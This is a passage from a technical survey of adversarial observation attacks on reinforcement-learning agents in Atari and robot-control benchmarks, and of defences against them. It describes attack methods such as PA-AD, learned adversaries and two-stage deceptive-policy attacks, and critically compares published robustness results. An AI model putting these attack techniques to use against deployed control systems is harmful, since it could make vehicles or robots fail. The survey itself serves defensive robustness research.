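Despite its high percentage on HalfCheetah, SA-PPO earns only 3,632 there without an attack, about half of ordinary PPO's 7,117. An operator who expects attacks to be rare might reasonably prefer the undefended agent, unless running backwards would be dangerous. On Ant, the defence reduces the reward without an attack by about a quarter.

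### Fragile networks and fragile policies

A penalty on changes in the agent's actions addresses a neural network's tendency to react sharply to tiny changes in its input. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* argues that an agent can also fail because its policy is fragile, meaning it depends on telling apart states that the attacker can make look alike.

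The paper illustrates this with an agent that has no neural network and instead stores a separate action for every cell of a grid, so there is no approximation error. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a target and −1 each time it encounters a trap. Without an attack, it always reaches the target. The adversary may report any of the four adjacent cells in place of the true one, and the worst adversary makes the agent run into a trap repeatedly. The paper gives the agent's reward under this attack as minus infinity. This must be an undiscounted total, since with the example's discount factor of 0.9, a reward of −1 at every step adds up to only −10.

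A stronger smoothness penalty would not fix this agent. If the agent had to act the same way in every pair of adjacent cells, it would have to act the same way in all connected cells and could only walk in a straight line. Memory does help. A solver for partially observable problems found a controller with eight memory states that earns almost the full reward against the same adversary. But the solver tailored the controller to that adversary, so an attacker retrained against the controller might still find a weakness.

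In Atari games with tiny budgets, the network is probably the main problem, because a change of one grey level doesn't hide the ball. In robot control, it is harder to tell whether the network is the main problem. In the 2021 Hopper experiments, raising the weight $\kappa$ of the SA penalty never made the agent as robust as agents trained alongside a learned adversary, and the largest weight, $\kappa=1$, cut the ordinary reward to 1,436.

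This is consistent with Hopper's policy being fragile, but it is not strong evidence that it is. These agents used convex relaxation, and if its bounds are loose, a large penalty can also reduce the ordinary reward without adding much robustness. Repeating the experiment with a better estimate of the largest change in action would help separate the two causes.

### PA-AD: learning which way to push the agent

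The learned adversary has to output a whole observation, which for an Atari game means 28,224 numbers. Sun and colleagues trained such adversaries against Atari agents for 5 to 10 million frames, and in most games the adversaries did no more harm than random noise.

Their own attack, policy adversarial actor director (PA-AD), exploits the fact that a false observation matters only through the agent's action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the attacker can learn which way to push the action probabilities and leave the search for a suitable image to a gradient method. PA-AD divides the work as follows:

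1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, reads the true state and chooses a direction in which to change the agent's action probabilities.
2. The actor uses the agent's weights to search the box for the observation that moves the probabilities as far as possible in that direction.
3. The agent acts on this observation, and the director receives the negative of the agent's reward.

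Suppose an agent moves left, stays or moves right with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the director chooses the direction $(-1,\,0,\,1)$. The actor then searches for an observation that shifts probability from left to right, such as one that gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). If the agent always takes its top action, the director picks an action and the actor searches for an observation that makes the agent take it. For continuous actions, the director picks a target action and the actor brings the agent's action as close to the target as possible. PA-AD is thus close to a minimal-divergence attack whose target comes from reinforcement learning.

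The actor always pushes as far as the box allows, because a larger push in a harmful direction does more harm. In a single state, the expected value of the agent's next action is an average weighted by the action probabilities, so it changes at a constant rate as those probabilities move in a fixed direction. Sun and colleagues use this property to prove that a perfect director and a perfect actor would form a worst-case adversary. In their experiments, the director is a trained network and the actor typically takes a single FGSM step, so the proof does not cover the attack they ran.

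On Atari, PA-AD needed only very small budgets. At a budget of 0.0002, about a twentieth of 1/255, an ordinary DQN agent for Pong scored −21 under PA-AD, compared with −10 under Huang and colleagues' attack, 15 under MAD and 20 under the learned adversary. On RoadRunner, PA-AD cut the score from 46,278 to zero at a budget of 0.0005, while the strongest of the other attacks cut it to 5,765. These scores are averages over 1,000 episodes.

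In the robot experiments, Sun and colleagues used the same agents and budgets as the 2021 experiments. The last two columns below show how much lower or higher the reward was under PA-AD than under the learned adversary.

| Task | PPO under PA-AD | SA-PPO under PA-AD | Difference, PPO | Difference, SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 160 | 856 | −476 | −220 |
| Walker2d | 804 | 1,042 | −282 | −1,866 |
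| Ant | −2,580 | −1,296 | −1,708 | −3,807 |
| HalfCheetah | −356 | 2,512 | +304 | −516 |

PA-AD was the stronger attack in seven of the eight cases, and it most changed how robust the defended agents appeared. It made SA-PPO run backwards on Ant, where the agent had seemed fairly robust, with 4,662 points under MAD and 2,511 under the learned adversary. On Walker2d, the defended agent's lead over the undefended one shrank from 1,822 points under the learned adversary to 238 under PA-AD. SA-PPO kept most of its ordinary reward under PA-AD only on HalfCheetah.

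Neither attack can replace the other, since the undefended HalfCheetah agent did worse under the learned adversary than under PA-AD. Part of PA-AD's advantage comes from using the agent's weights. Before training, the director does about as much harm as MAD because the actor makes large changes to the agent's actions, while the learned adversary does about as much as random noise. The director's smaller output also shortens training, which took 3.76 hours for one Ant attacker with PA-AD and 4.88 hours with the learned adversary.

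### Learning the harmful behaviour first

Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the planning from the perturbations completely. They first train a "deceptive policy" $\pi^-$, which controls the robot or game directly and tries to earn as little reward as possible. They then attack the agent by searching, at each step, for the observation that makes it behave most like this policy:

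$$\nu(s)=\arg\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\,\Vert\,\pi^-(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

This is a minimal-divergence attack with the usual order of the two distributions reversed. Its target reflects long-term effects, because the deceptive policy has learned which actions lead to low reward later.

Earlier attacks that used $Q$ were designed on the assumption that the agent would go back to behaving normally after the present step. Qiaoben and colleagues assume instead that the attacker will be able to make it behave almost as badly as possible. In the example from the start of this section, the deceptive policy goes on and turns right, so the two-stage attack finds the worst outcome. But if the budget were too small to make the agent turn right, the attack would still let it go on, and the agent would earn the full 10. The learned adversary and PA-AD would learn in training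 that they can't reverse the second decision, and would make the agent stop for 5. For the same reason, the paper's proof that its attack is stronger than others requires the agent to imitate the deceptive policy closely.

In exchange, the attack takes little computation. The deceptive policies for Atari trained for 1 million steps, compared with 10 million for the DQN agents, and the attacker's network does not have to output an image. Qiaoben and colleagues trained five deceptive policies for each test and used the one with the median reward.

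They attacked the undefended PPO agents released with the 2021 paper and also ran the learned adversary for comparison:

| Task | Budget | No attack | Learned adversary | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.07 | 3,290 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 4,491 | 880 | −30 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,861 | −493 | −841 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,102 | −658 | −315 |

The Walker2d budget is three times the usual one, so the score of −30 is not comparable with the score of 804 under PA-AD. On HalfCheetah the two-stage attack did about as much harm as PA-AD, but on Ant it did far less at the same budget.

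On Atari, the attack reduced DQN agents' scores almost to the minimum. With ten-step PGD, the average score fell from 9,402 to 14 on Qbert and from 509 to 0 on Space Invaders. The allowed perturbations were large, since random noise of the same size alone cut the Space Invaders score to 217. Each score is an average over only five episodes. More PGD steps did not always make the attack stronger. An agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, scored 47 on Qbert under the single-step version and 301 under the ten-step one. Qiaoben and colleagues tested no defended agents.

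### One Walker2d agent with three different scores

Results for the SA-PPO agent on Walker2d show how much measured robustness can depend on the effort behind the attack. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reduced the reward of their convex-relaxation agent from 4,487 to 2,076. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* lists the same reward without an attack and the same standard deviation, 61, so the agent is probably the same one. In that paper, however, RS reduced its reward only to 3,808, and the learned adversary, the strongest of six attacks, reduced it to 2,908. PA-AD later reduced it to 1,042.

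An optimal attack could not leave an agent with more reward than another attack with the same budget. If these results are for the same agent, the learned adversary left it with at least 1,866 points more than the worst case, and the 2020 attacks came closer. The 2021 paper does not discuss the difference, which may have several causes.

- **A missing attack.** The 2020 tests included a hybrid of RS and MAD, which the later tests left out. This probably explains only a little. On the SGLD agent for the same task, no attack in 2020 improved on RS by more than 138 points, while the gap to explain here is 1,732.
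- **A poor set of RS networks.** Both papers trained 30 value networks with the same settings, but each training run turns out differently. RS can fail badly. When Qiaoben and colleagues used it on the released Hopper agent, it left 2,808, about the same as random noise, where the 2021 paper had reported 794 with a slightly larger budget. The learned adversary gave almost identical results in the two papers, 637 and 636.
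- **A change in the test procedure.** The undefended Hopper agent also appears to be the same in 2020 and 2021, with rewards of 3,168 and 3,167 and equal standard deviations. Random noise left it with 2,915 in 2020 and 2,101 in 2021. Random noise needs no training, so something else about the test must have changed.
- **A different agent.** The 2021 paper describes training 21 agents with each method and reporting the median one. Its list of training settings gives no penalty weight for the Walker2d agent, which makes its origin hard to check. A new agent with exactly the same average and standard deviation would be a remarkable coincidence, but the paper may have carried over the old figure for the reward without an attack.

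The main cause is most likely a poor set of RS networks, given how differently RS performed on Hopper, but the published figures aren't enough to be certain.

Whatever made RS weaker, the learned adversary should have found a perturbation at least as harmful as those of 2020. Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that it might not have because few PPO settings produce a strong attack. They trained the adversary against the undefended Walker2d agent with 216 combinations of settings. Only one combination reduced the average reward to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the reward without an attack. With PA-AD, about a tenth of the combinations reduced the reward to between 500 and 1,000, and another tenth reduced it to between 1,000 and 2,000.

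An evaluator who tried 100 of the 216 combinations at random would have had a 46 per cent chance of including the one that worked. With ten combinations, the chance would have been 5 per cent, and the evaluator would probably have concluded that an undefended agent was robust.

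## 2021 to 2026: defences built for trained attackers

Once attackers could learn to plan ahead, researchers began to train agents against them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* introduced one such method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA).

### Training the agent and the adversary in turn

ATLA starts with an untrained agent and an untrained adversary, and repeats two steps:

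1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the agent on its false observations, and use PPO to raise the agent's reward.
2. Hold the agent fixed, run the pair again, and use PPO to lower that reward.

During step 1, the fixed adversary acts like a noisy sensor, so the agent's task is a partially observable MDP and past observations can help it choose an action. Suppose the agent reads a joint angle of 10 degrees, and the true angle could be 8 or 12. If the last few readings were near 6 and the joint moves slowly, 8 is more likely. ATLA lets the agent use such clues by giving it a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries a summary of earlier observations from one time step to the next.

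The paper also combined ATLA with the SA regulariser. Convex relaxation of an LSTM takes a lot of computation, so the combined agents used two steps of SGLD instead.

The table gives the average reward without an attack, then the lowest average under six attacks: random noise, the critic attack, MAD, snooping, RS and the learned adversary. The budgets are the same as in the earlier tests of the learned adversary.

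| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| PPO, LSTM | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,696 / −513 | 5,609 / −886 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA, LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
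| ATLA, LSTM and SA regulariser | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Memory helped little when agents had not trained under attack. Without memory, ATLA did worse under attack than SA-PPO on all four tasks, although the paper's text claims that it did better on Hopper and Walker2d. With an LSTM, ATLA did better than SA-PPO on those two tasks but still worse on the other two, especially Ant.

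Adding the regulariser to ATLA with an LSTM raised the lowest reward by 3,049 points on Ant, 2,321 on HalfCheetah and 548 on Hopper, and made no real difference on Walker2d. It also did little to reduce reward without an attack. On HalfCheetah, the combined agent earned 6,157 without an attack, while SA-PPO earned 3,632. The regulariser was therefore most useful in combination with the other two methods. The adversary's contribution is less clear, because the experiment has no LSTM agent trained with the regulariser but without the adversary.

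The combined agents also used much larger penalty weights than SA-PPO, with 0.3 instead of 0.03 on Hopper and 0.1 instead of 0.003 on Ant. Part of the increase may only compensate for the solver, since two steps of SGLD give a smaller estimate of the change in action than a convex upper bound does.

SA-PPO was a well-tuned baseline. The researchers trained 21 agents for each candidate penalty weight and kept the weight whose median agent did best under attack. However, on every task except Ant, the ATLA agents trained for 5 million steps and the SA-PPO agents for 2 million.

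Each row describes the median of 21 agents, but the researchers ranked the agents using only the four older attacks: random noise, critic, MAD and RS. They searched for an agent's strongest learned adversary only after choosing that agent, so it may not be the median agent under the learned attack. The adversaries for LSTM agents also used LSTMs.

Even this search missed perturbations within the budget. RS reduced the combined agent's score to 3,239 on Walker2d and 4,806 on HalfCheetah, compared with 3,663 and 5,058 under the learned adversary. Robustness also depended on when training stopped. On Hopper, the combined agent scored 3,181 under RS after 80 per cent of its training, but only 2,244 at the end.

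### Changing the attacker

Sun and colleagues attacked the combined ATLA agents with PA-AD, in which a trained director chooses how to push the agent's action. They also trained new agents in alternation with PA-AD, a method they call PA-ATLA.

| Task | ATLA, learned adversary | ATLA, PA-AD | PA-ATLA, learned adversary | PA-ATLA, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
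| Walker2d | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| Ant | 3,765 | 220 | 3,694 | 2,986 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,058 | 2,576 | 4,872 | 3,840 |

PA-AD removed most of the robustness that the ATLA agent had seemed to have on Ant. On Walker2d, the agent scored only 182 points more than SA-PPO under the same attack.

PA-ATLA agents did far better than ATLA agents under PA-AD, but slightly worse under the learned adversary. The gap under the learned adversary is only about twice its uncertainty on each task, but it has the same sign on all four. Agents seem to specialise in resisting the kind of attacker they were trained against. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent scored about 1,000 points lower under the learned adversary than under PA-AD, so testing it only with PA-AD, its training attacker, would have overestimated its worst-case score by about that much.

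### WocaR-RL: estimating the worst case without an attacker

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning needs its own experience of the environment, and it may still be far from the worst one. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), Liang, Sun and colleagues avoid training one. Their method, worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR-RL), learns a second action value:

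$$\underline Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\Big].$$

The set $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains every action that some allowed false observation could make the agent take in state $s'$. Liang and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution, which is the value of taking action $a$ now and then facing the worst adversary from the next state onwards.

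In the previous section's example, the agent can stop and earn 5, or go on and earn 10 if it then turns left and nothing if it turns right. If an attacker can cause either turn, going on has a worst-attack value of 0, against 5 for stopping, so WocaR-RL favours stopping. The SA regulariser would make the agent go on more consistently, which helps only if training can also protect the left turn.

The method uses network bounds to approximate $A_{\text{adv}}$, the set of actions an attacker can cause, because computing it exactly is too hard. For a robot, convex relaxation gives a range for each joint's torque. For a game, an action is included if its upper bound is above the lower bound of every other action. Loose bounds add actions that no attacker can cause, so they make the estimate too pessimistic but never too optimistic.

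A network called the worst-attack critic learns $\underline Q$ from the transitions that ordinary training already collects. For continuous actions, 50 steps of gradient descent are used to search for the lowest value in the range, and this search takes 18 per cent of the training time. The result is an estimate, not a certificate, because gradient descent can miss the lowest value and the critic can be wrong.

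Training then raises the probability of actions with a high $\underline Q$. It also keeps the SA regulariser, but multiplies the penalty in each state by an importance weight,

$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a).$$

In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is near the agent's paddle and low when the choice of move matters little. Lin and colleagues' 2017 attack used a similar gap to decide which frames to perturb. PPO has no $Q$, so its weight is $V(s)-\min_a\underline Q(s,a)$.

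The paper's descriptions of its solvers are inconsistent. The algorithm listing uses SGLD for the penalty, but the implementation notes specify convex relaxation for the penalty and PGD for the policy's bounds. If PGD computed those bounds, they could be too narrow and the worst-case estimate too high.

#### Results and cost against ATLA and PA-ATLA

The next table covers five attacks: random noise, MAD, RS, the learned adversary and PA-AD. For each of the last two, Liang and colleagues trained 100 adversaries against the agent and reported the strongest. Each cell gives the reward without an attack, then the lowest reward under any of the five.

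| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,292 / −1,296 | 3,632 / 2,512 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 5,076 / 1,544 | 4,724 / 2,674 |
| ATLA, LSTM and SA regulariser | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 5,359 / 220 | 6,157 / 2,576 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 5,469 / 2,986 | 6,289 / 3,840 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 5,596 / 3,164 | 6,032 / 4,269 |

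WocaR-PPO had the highest reward under attack on every task, and its ordinary reward was close to PA-ATLA's. It also took less training. On Hopper it needed 2 million steps and 2.3 hours, compared with 5 million steps and 5.2 hours for PA-ATLA. On Ant it needed 7.5 million steps and 8.7 hours, compared with 10 million steps and 12.3 hours for PA-ATLA. When Liang and colleagues limited PA-ATLA to the same number of steps as WocaR-PPO, PA-ATLA's lowest reward on Ant dropped from 2,986 to 1,765.

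On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, while the WocaR-PPO agent walked with its body lowered. Liang and colleagues take the hopping as a possible sign of overfitting to one attacker.

Some of WocaR-PPO's gain over SA-PPO may come from its network, because according to the implementation notes, WocaR-PPO uses an LSTM, while the SA-PPO agent has no memory. When Liang and colleagues added the importance weight to SA-PPO, the agent became more robust on all four tasks, which is better evidence that the weight itself helps.

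Liang and colleagues write that they reproduced the ATLA and PA-ATLA results, but all the averages for these two methods in the main comparison equal those that Sun and colleagues had published. They are probably the old results, so WocaR-PPO may have faced a stronger or weaker set of attackers than the two baselines did. Several standard deviations differ, however. For PA-ATLA on Ant under PA-AD, the standard deviation is 864 in the earlier paper and 364 in the later one. WocaR-PPO's lead there is 178 points, which is about 1.4 times the lead's uncertainty with the first figure and 3.2 times with the second.

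In Andam and colleagues' 2026 tests on HalfCheetah, the score of an agent trained with WocaR-RL alone fell to −89. Liang and colleagues had reported 4,269 at the same budget, and the later test casts more doubt on that result. The agents came from different training runs and software, so the later score does not refute the earlier one, but the method evidently does not reliably produce a robust agent.

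#### The DQN version

On Atari games, WocaR-RL uses separate networks for ordinary values, worst-attack values and the policy. Liang and colleagues compared it with SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN, choosing SA-DQN's penalty weight from the three values used in 2020. They trained the PA-AD attackers for 5 million frames. Each table cell lists the score without an attack, then the scores under PA-AD at budgets of 1/255 and 3/255.

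| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / 20.4 / 18.7 | 21 / 20.3 / 13.2 | 21 / 21.0 / 19.7 |
| Freeway | 30.0 / 20.1 / 9.5 | 33.1 / 18.5 / 10.8 | 31.2 / 24.9 / 12.3 |
| BankHeist | 1,245 / 1,054 / 489 | 1,178 / 1,035 / 508 | 1,220 / 1,096 / 754 |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 / 38,432 / 5,516 | 44,675 / 36,310 / 1,290 | 44,156 / 38,954 / 8,239 |

At the smaller budget, the three defences differ little except on Freeway. At the larger one, WocaR-DQN scores highest in every game but still loses about four-fifths of its RoadRunner score. WocaR-DQN took 18 hours to train, about as long as RADIAL-DQN and half as long as SA-DQN.

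SA-DQN's Freeway scores are hard to reconcile with the 2020 results. The 2020 convex-relaxation agent had an action certification rate of 1.000 in this game at 1/255, so no attack within that budget could have lowered its score in the tested episodes. In the later tests, PA-AD reduced SA-DQN's score from 30 to 20.1, and even a single FGSM step reduced it to 27.2. Either this agent had a lower certification rate, or the attacks exceeded the budget. Computing its certification rate would help determine which.

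PA-ATLA has no DQN version, so Liang and colleagues compared it with WocaR-RL using A2C agents on BankHeist. Under PA-AD at 3/255, the SA-A2C agent scored 644, the PA-ATLA agent 757 and the WocaR-A2C agent 879. Without an attack, they scored 1,029, 1,076 and 1,089 respectively.

### Reducing the largest error in Q

ATLA and WocaR-RL both treat the policy itself as a source of weakness. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* instead makes a consistency assumption, that small perturbations don't change the best action. Under this assumption, training only has to bring the network close enough to the ordinary optimal policy.

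The paper argues that DQN measures closeness in the wrong way. DQN learns by reducing the Bellman error, the difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The paper shows that keeping this error small on average, in the $L^1$ norm, does not ensure robustness. What matters is the largest error over all states:

$$\lVert \mathcal T Q-Q\rVert_\infty=\max_{s,a}\big|(\mathcal T Q)(s,a)-Q(s,a)\big|,$$

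where $\mathcal T Q$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

Suppose the error is 0 on 9,999 observations and 5 on one more, so the average is 0.0005 and the maximum is 5. If the agent never sees that one observation in ordinary play, the error doesn't affect its performance. But an attacker can present the observation whenever the true state is close enough to it, and an error of 5 can easily make the agent rank the wrong action highest.

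Li and colleagues propose the consistent adversarial robust deep Q-network (CAR-DQN), which minimises a substitute for the largest error because the largest error cannot be calculated directly. The game responds to the true state, so the agent never observes during training what reward and next state would follow if the false observation were real. It is also impossible to check every state in a continuous state space. They prove a bound relating the substitute to the intended objective, and extend the approach to PPO.

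The infinity error is stricter than the SA regulariser. If "left" is worth 10 and "stay" 9, the SA hinge does not penalise estimates of 3 and 1 on a false observation, provided the gap of 2 exceeds its margin. The order is right, but the new objective would count the errors of 7 and 8 in full.

The 2024 paper reports top-tier performance for CAR-DQN on several benchmarks, but whether the approach is enough depends on how well the consistency assumption holds. If the assumption held exactly, an agent without memory could be optimal under attack. In the ATLA experiments, replacing the memoryless network with an LSTM raised the lowest reward on all four robot tasks, including from 2,213 to 3,219 on Walker2d. This suggests that past observations carry useful information in these tasks, though the LSTM may have been easier to train. The experiments do not test the assumption directly, because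 the theorem applies to tasks with finitely many actions.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Training under attack can also fail because the attack is too strong for the agent to learn anything. This may be why the 2020 PPO agents never learned to walk. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the attack's strength to the situation. Its example is a robot that must cross a narrow bridge. On open ground the robot can recover from a large error in its observations, but on the bridge the same error may make the task impossible.

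They allow an attack only if an agent adapted to it could still obtain a value of at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{nat}}-Q_{\text{worst}}),$$

where $Q_{\text{nat}}$ is the best value without an attack, $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the best value under the strongest attack, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If the two values are 100 and 20 and $\alpha=0.6$, the attack must leave at least 68 within reach.

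The choice of $\alpha$ also determines how much ordinary reward the agent should give up for safety. When the attacks use their full allowance, the agent prefers a safer route if the gain in $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in $Q_{\text{nat}}$. Suppose a risky route is worth 10 without an attack and 0 in the worst case, while a safe one is worth 8 and 4. Choosing the safe route then loses 2 in $Q_{\text{nat}}$ and gains 4 in $Q_{\text{worst}}$. The agent takes it when $\alpha=0.6$, because the gain only has to exceed 3, but takes the risky route when $\alpha=0.7$, because the gain would have to exceed about 4.7.

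These best values are unknown for a deep network, so Schott and colleagues estimate them with critics and a slowly updated copy of the agent. At each step they test 40 perturbation sizes and find the largest that meets the condition. They then draw the size from an exponential distribution that exceeds this limit 1 per cent of the time. The average perturbation is about 22 per cent of the limit, so most training attacks are mild. A gradient method, such as the corrected critic attack, sets the perturbation's direction.

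The experiments used HalfCheetah and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns a stochastic policy and $Q$. After 20 million steps of ordinary training, the agents trained under attack for another 30 million. Agents that trained at one fixed attack strength were robust mainly near that strength. Drawing the strength at random gave broader protection, and the new method with $\alpha=0.6$ usually did better than that, including when there was no attack.

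These results don't show how the method compares with SA-PPO or WocaR-RL. Schott and colleagues used three training runs per setting, did not include the SA regulariser as a baseline, and limited the perturbation's straight-line length to at most 0.2 in the tests. Even if both experiments scale observations in the same way, the usual HalfCheetah box allows perturbations of up to about 0.62 at its corners. They tested the method against random noise and two gradient methods, all of which choose each perturbation for the current step only.

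## 2021 to 2026: tests that drop the assumptions of the standard attack

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows the agent's weights or can train against the agent for millions of steps, has as much time as it needs to compute each perturbation, and can choose any perturbation within a small box at every step. An attacker outside the laboratory will lack some of these advantages, but it also doesn't have to keep its perturbations within the box. From 2021 onwards, several groups changed these assumptions, although not all of them tested agents trained with the SA regulariser.

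### Changes that a camera could cause

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, dropped the standard box, which limits how much each pixel may change. She changed the brightness and contrast of Atari frames, blurred them, rotated them by a few degrees, shifted them by a pixel or two, tilted their perspective and added compression artefacts. None of these changes requires access to the agent's weights. Some lie far outside the box, as did Russo and Proutiere's one-pixel shifts of a Pong paddle.

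Korkmaz measured damage as the score lost divided by the largest possible loss, so 0 means no effect and 1 means the lowest possible score. On undefended agents for five games, the changes did about as much damage as Carlini–Wagner perturbations computed from the agent's own network, and sometimes more. On JamesBond, changing the brightness and contrast caused damage of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for Carlini–Wagner.

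She then applied the same changes to defended agents on two games. Each cell gives the average impact over ten runs on SA-DQN, RADIAL-DQN and an ordinary agent.

| Change | BankHeist | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.96 / 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Perspective | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
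| Blur | 0.00 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.81 / 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

The defences gave almost no protection, except that SA-DQN was immune to blur on BankHeist. But these figures can't be used to rank the agents, because Korkmaz used the same perturbation strengths as in her tests on undefended agents, where they had already caused near-total failure.

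Her stronger claim, that ordinary agents are more robust than defended ones, rests on a further test in which she varied the strengths. Brightness offsets between 3.1 and 20 ruined the defended agents' play but had a negligible effect on the ordinary agent. The offsets appear to be in grey levels, since another of her settings subtracts 275. If so, 3.1 is about three times the budget used to train the defended agents.

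An ordinary agent can fail under one grey level of adversarial noise yet tolerate 20 levels of extra brightness. Suppose its preference for one move over another depends on $10x_1-10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of two pixels. Changing each pixel by 0.1 in the worst direction moves the result by 2, but brightening both by 0.1 leaves it unchanged. Training with a penalty on the worst change might replace this expression with $3x_1+3x_2$. The worst change then falls to 0.6, but brightening both pixels by 0.1 now also moves the result by 0.6.

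Her brightness result is harder to reconcile with that of Oikarinen and colleagues, whose SA-DQN agents kept a perfect score on Pong and nearly all their reward on BankHeist under PGD at 3/255. The 3/255 limit allows PGD to brighten every pixel by three levels. Either PGD failed to find a simple and highly damaging attack, or the two studies used agents or image processing that differ in some important way. Running the brightness test on the released agents would help show which explanation is right.

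Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to a frame, and that training against fine detail makes an agent more vulnerable to other changes. Her measurements show that the various changes affect different ranges of spatial frequency. Testing the rest of her explanation would require training agents against perturbations in other ranges.

### Perturbations that change slowly

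The standard attacker can push a reading to one side of the box at one step and to the other side at the next. Many real disturbances do not behave this way. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of wind, which seldom reverses from one moment to the next. The paper, by several of the researchers behind WocaR-RL, adds a second limit to the usual one. With $p_t$ for the perturbation at step $t$,

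$$\lVert p_t\rVert\le\varepsilon,\qquad \lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\bar\varepsilon ,$$

and $\bar\varepsilon$ is usually a fifth of $\varepsilon$. On Hopper, where $\varepsilon=0.075$, an attacker would need ten steps to move a coordinate from one edge of the box to the other.

Every sequence of perturbations that meets both limits also meets the first one alone, so the worst linked attack cannot do more harm than the worst standard attack. In practice, the linked attacks that attackers find sometimes do more harm than the standard ones they find, because there are fewer possibilities to search. When Liang and colleagues attacked a WocaR-PPO agent with different values of $\bar\varepsilon$, the attack worked well at 0.02 and became weaker as they relaxed the limit. A perfect attacker would do at least as much harm under a looser limit, so the search must have missed more harmful perturbations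 that the looser limits allowed.

Their defence, GRAD, extends the idea of training an agent and an attacker in turn:

1. Keep a collection of agents and a collection of attackers, and play them against each other.
2. Find a mixture of agents and a mixture of attackers such that neither side would gain by changing its own mixture (a Nash equilibrium).
3. Train a new agent against the mixture of attackers and a new attacker against the mixture of agents, add both to the collections, and repeat.

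In ATLA, the agent trains against only the latest attacker, so it can forget how to resist earlier ones. GRAD is proven to converge to an approximate equilibrium only for tasks with a finite number of actions, which excludes the robots in the experiments.

Under linked attacks, GRAD's average reward was 45 per cent higher than the strongest baseline's. The advantage was smaller in a variant where the second limit applies to the average of the past ten perturbations:

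| Agent | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR-PPO | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead over the better baseline ranges from 5 per cent on HalfCheetah to 36 per cent on Humanoid. Some of this lead may come from longer training, because the GRAD agents trained for 10 or 20 million steps and the ATLA baselines for 2 or 10 million. WocaR-PPO's scores on the first four tasks are all within 135 points of its lowest scores under standard attacks in 2022, so this attack variant did little or no extra damage to its performance.

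Liang and colleagues did not test SA-PPO. The nearest substitute is WocaR-PPO, but it combines the SA regulariser with other defences, so its results can't isolate the regulariser's effect.

#### Agents with a safety limit

In *constrained* reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a threshold. The cost might count the steps on which a vehicle exceeds a speed limit. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study linked attacks on such agents, and they let the limit on each change grow:

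$$\bar\varepsilon_t=\bar\varepsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\lVert p_{t-1}\rVert .$$

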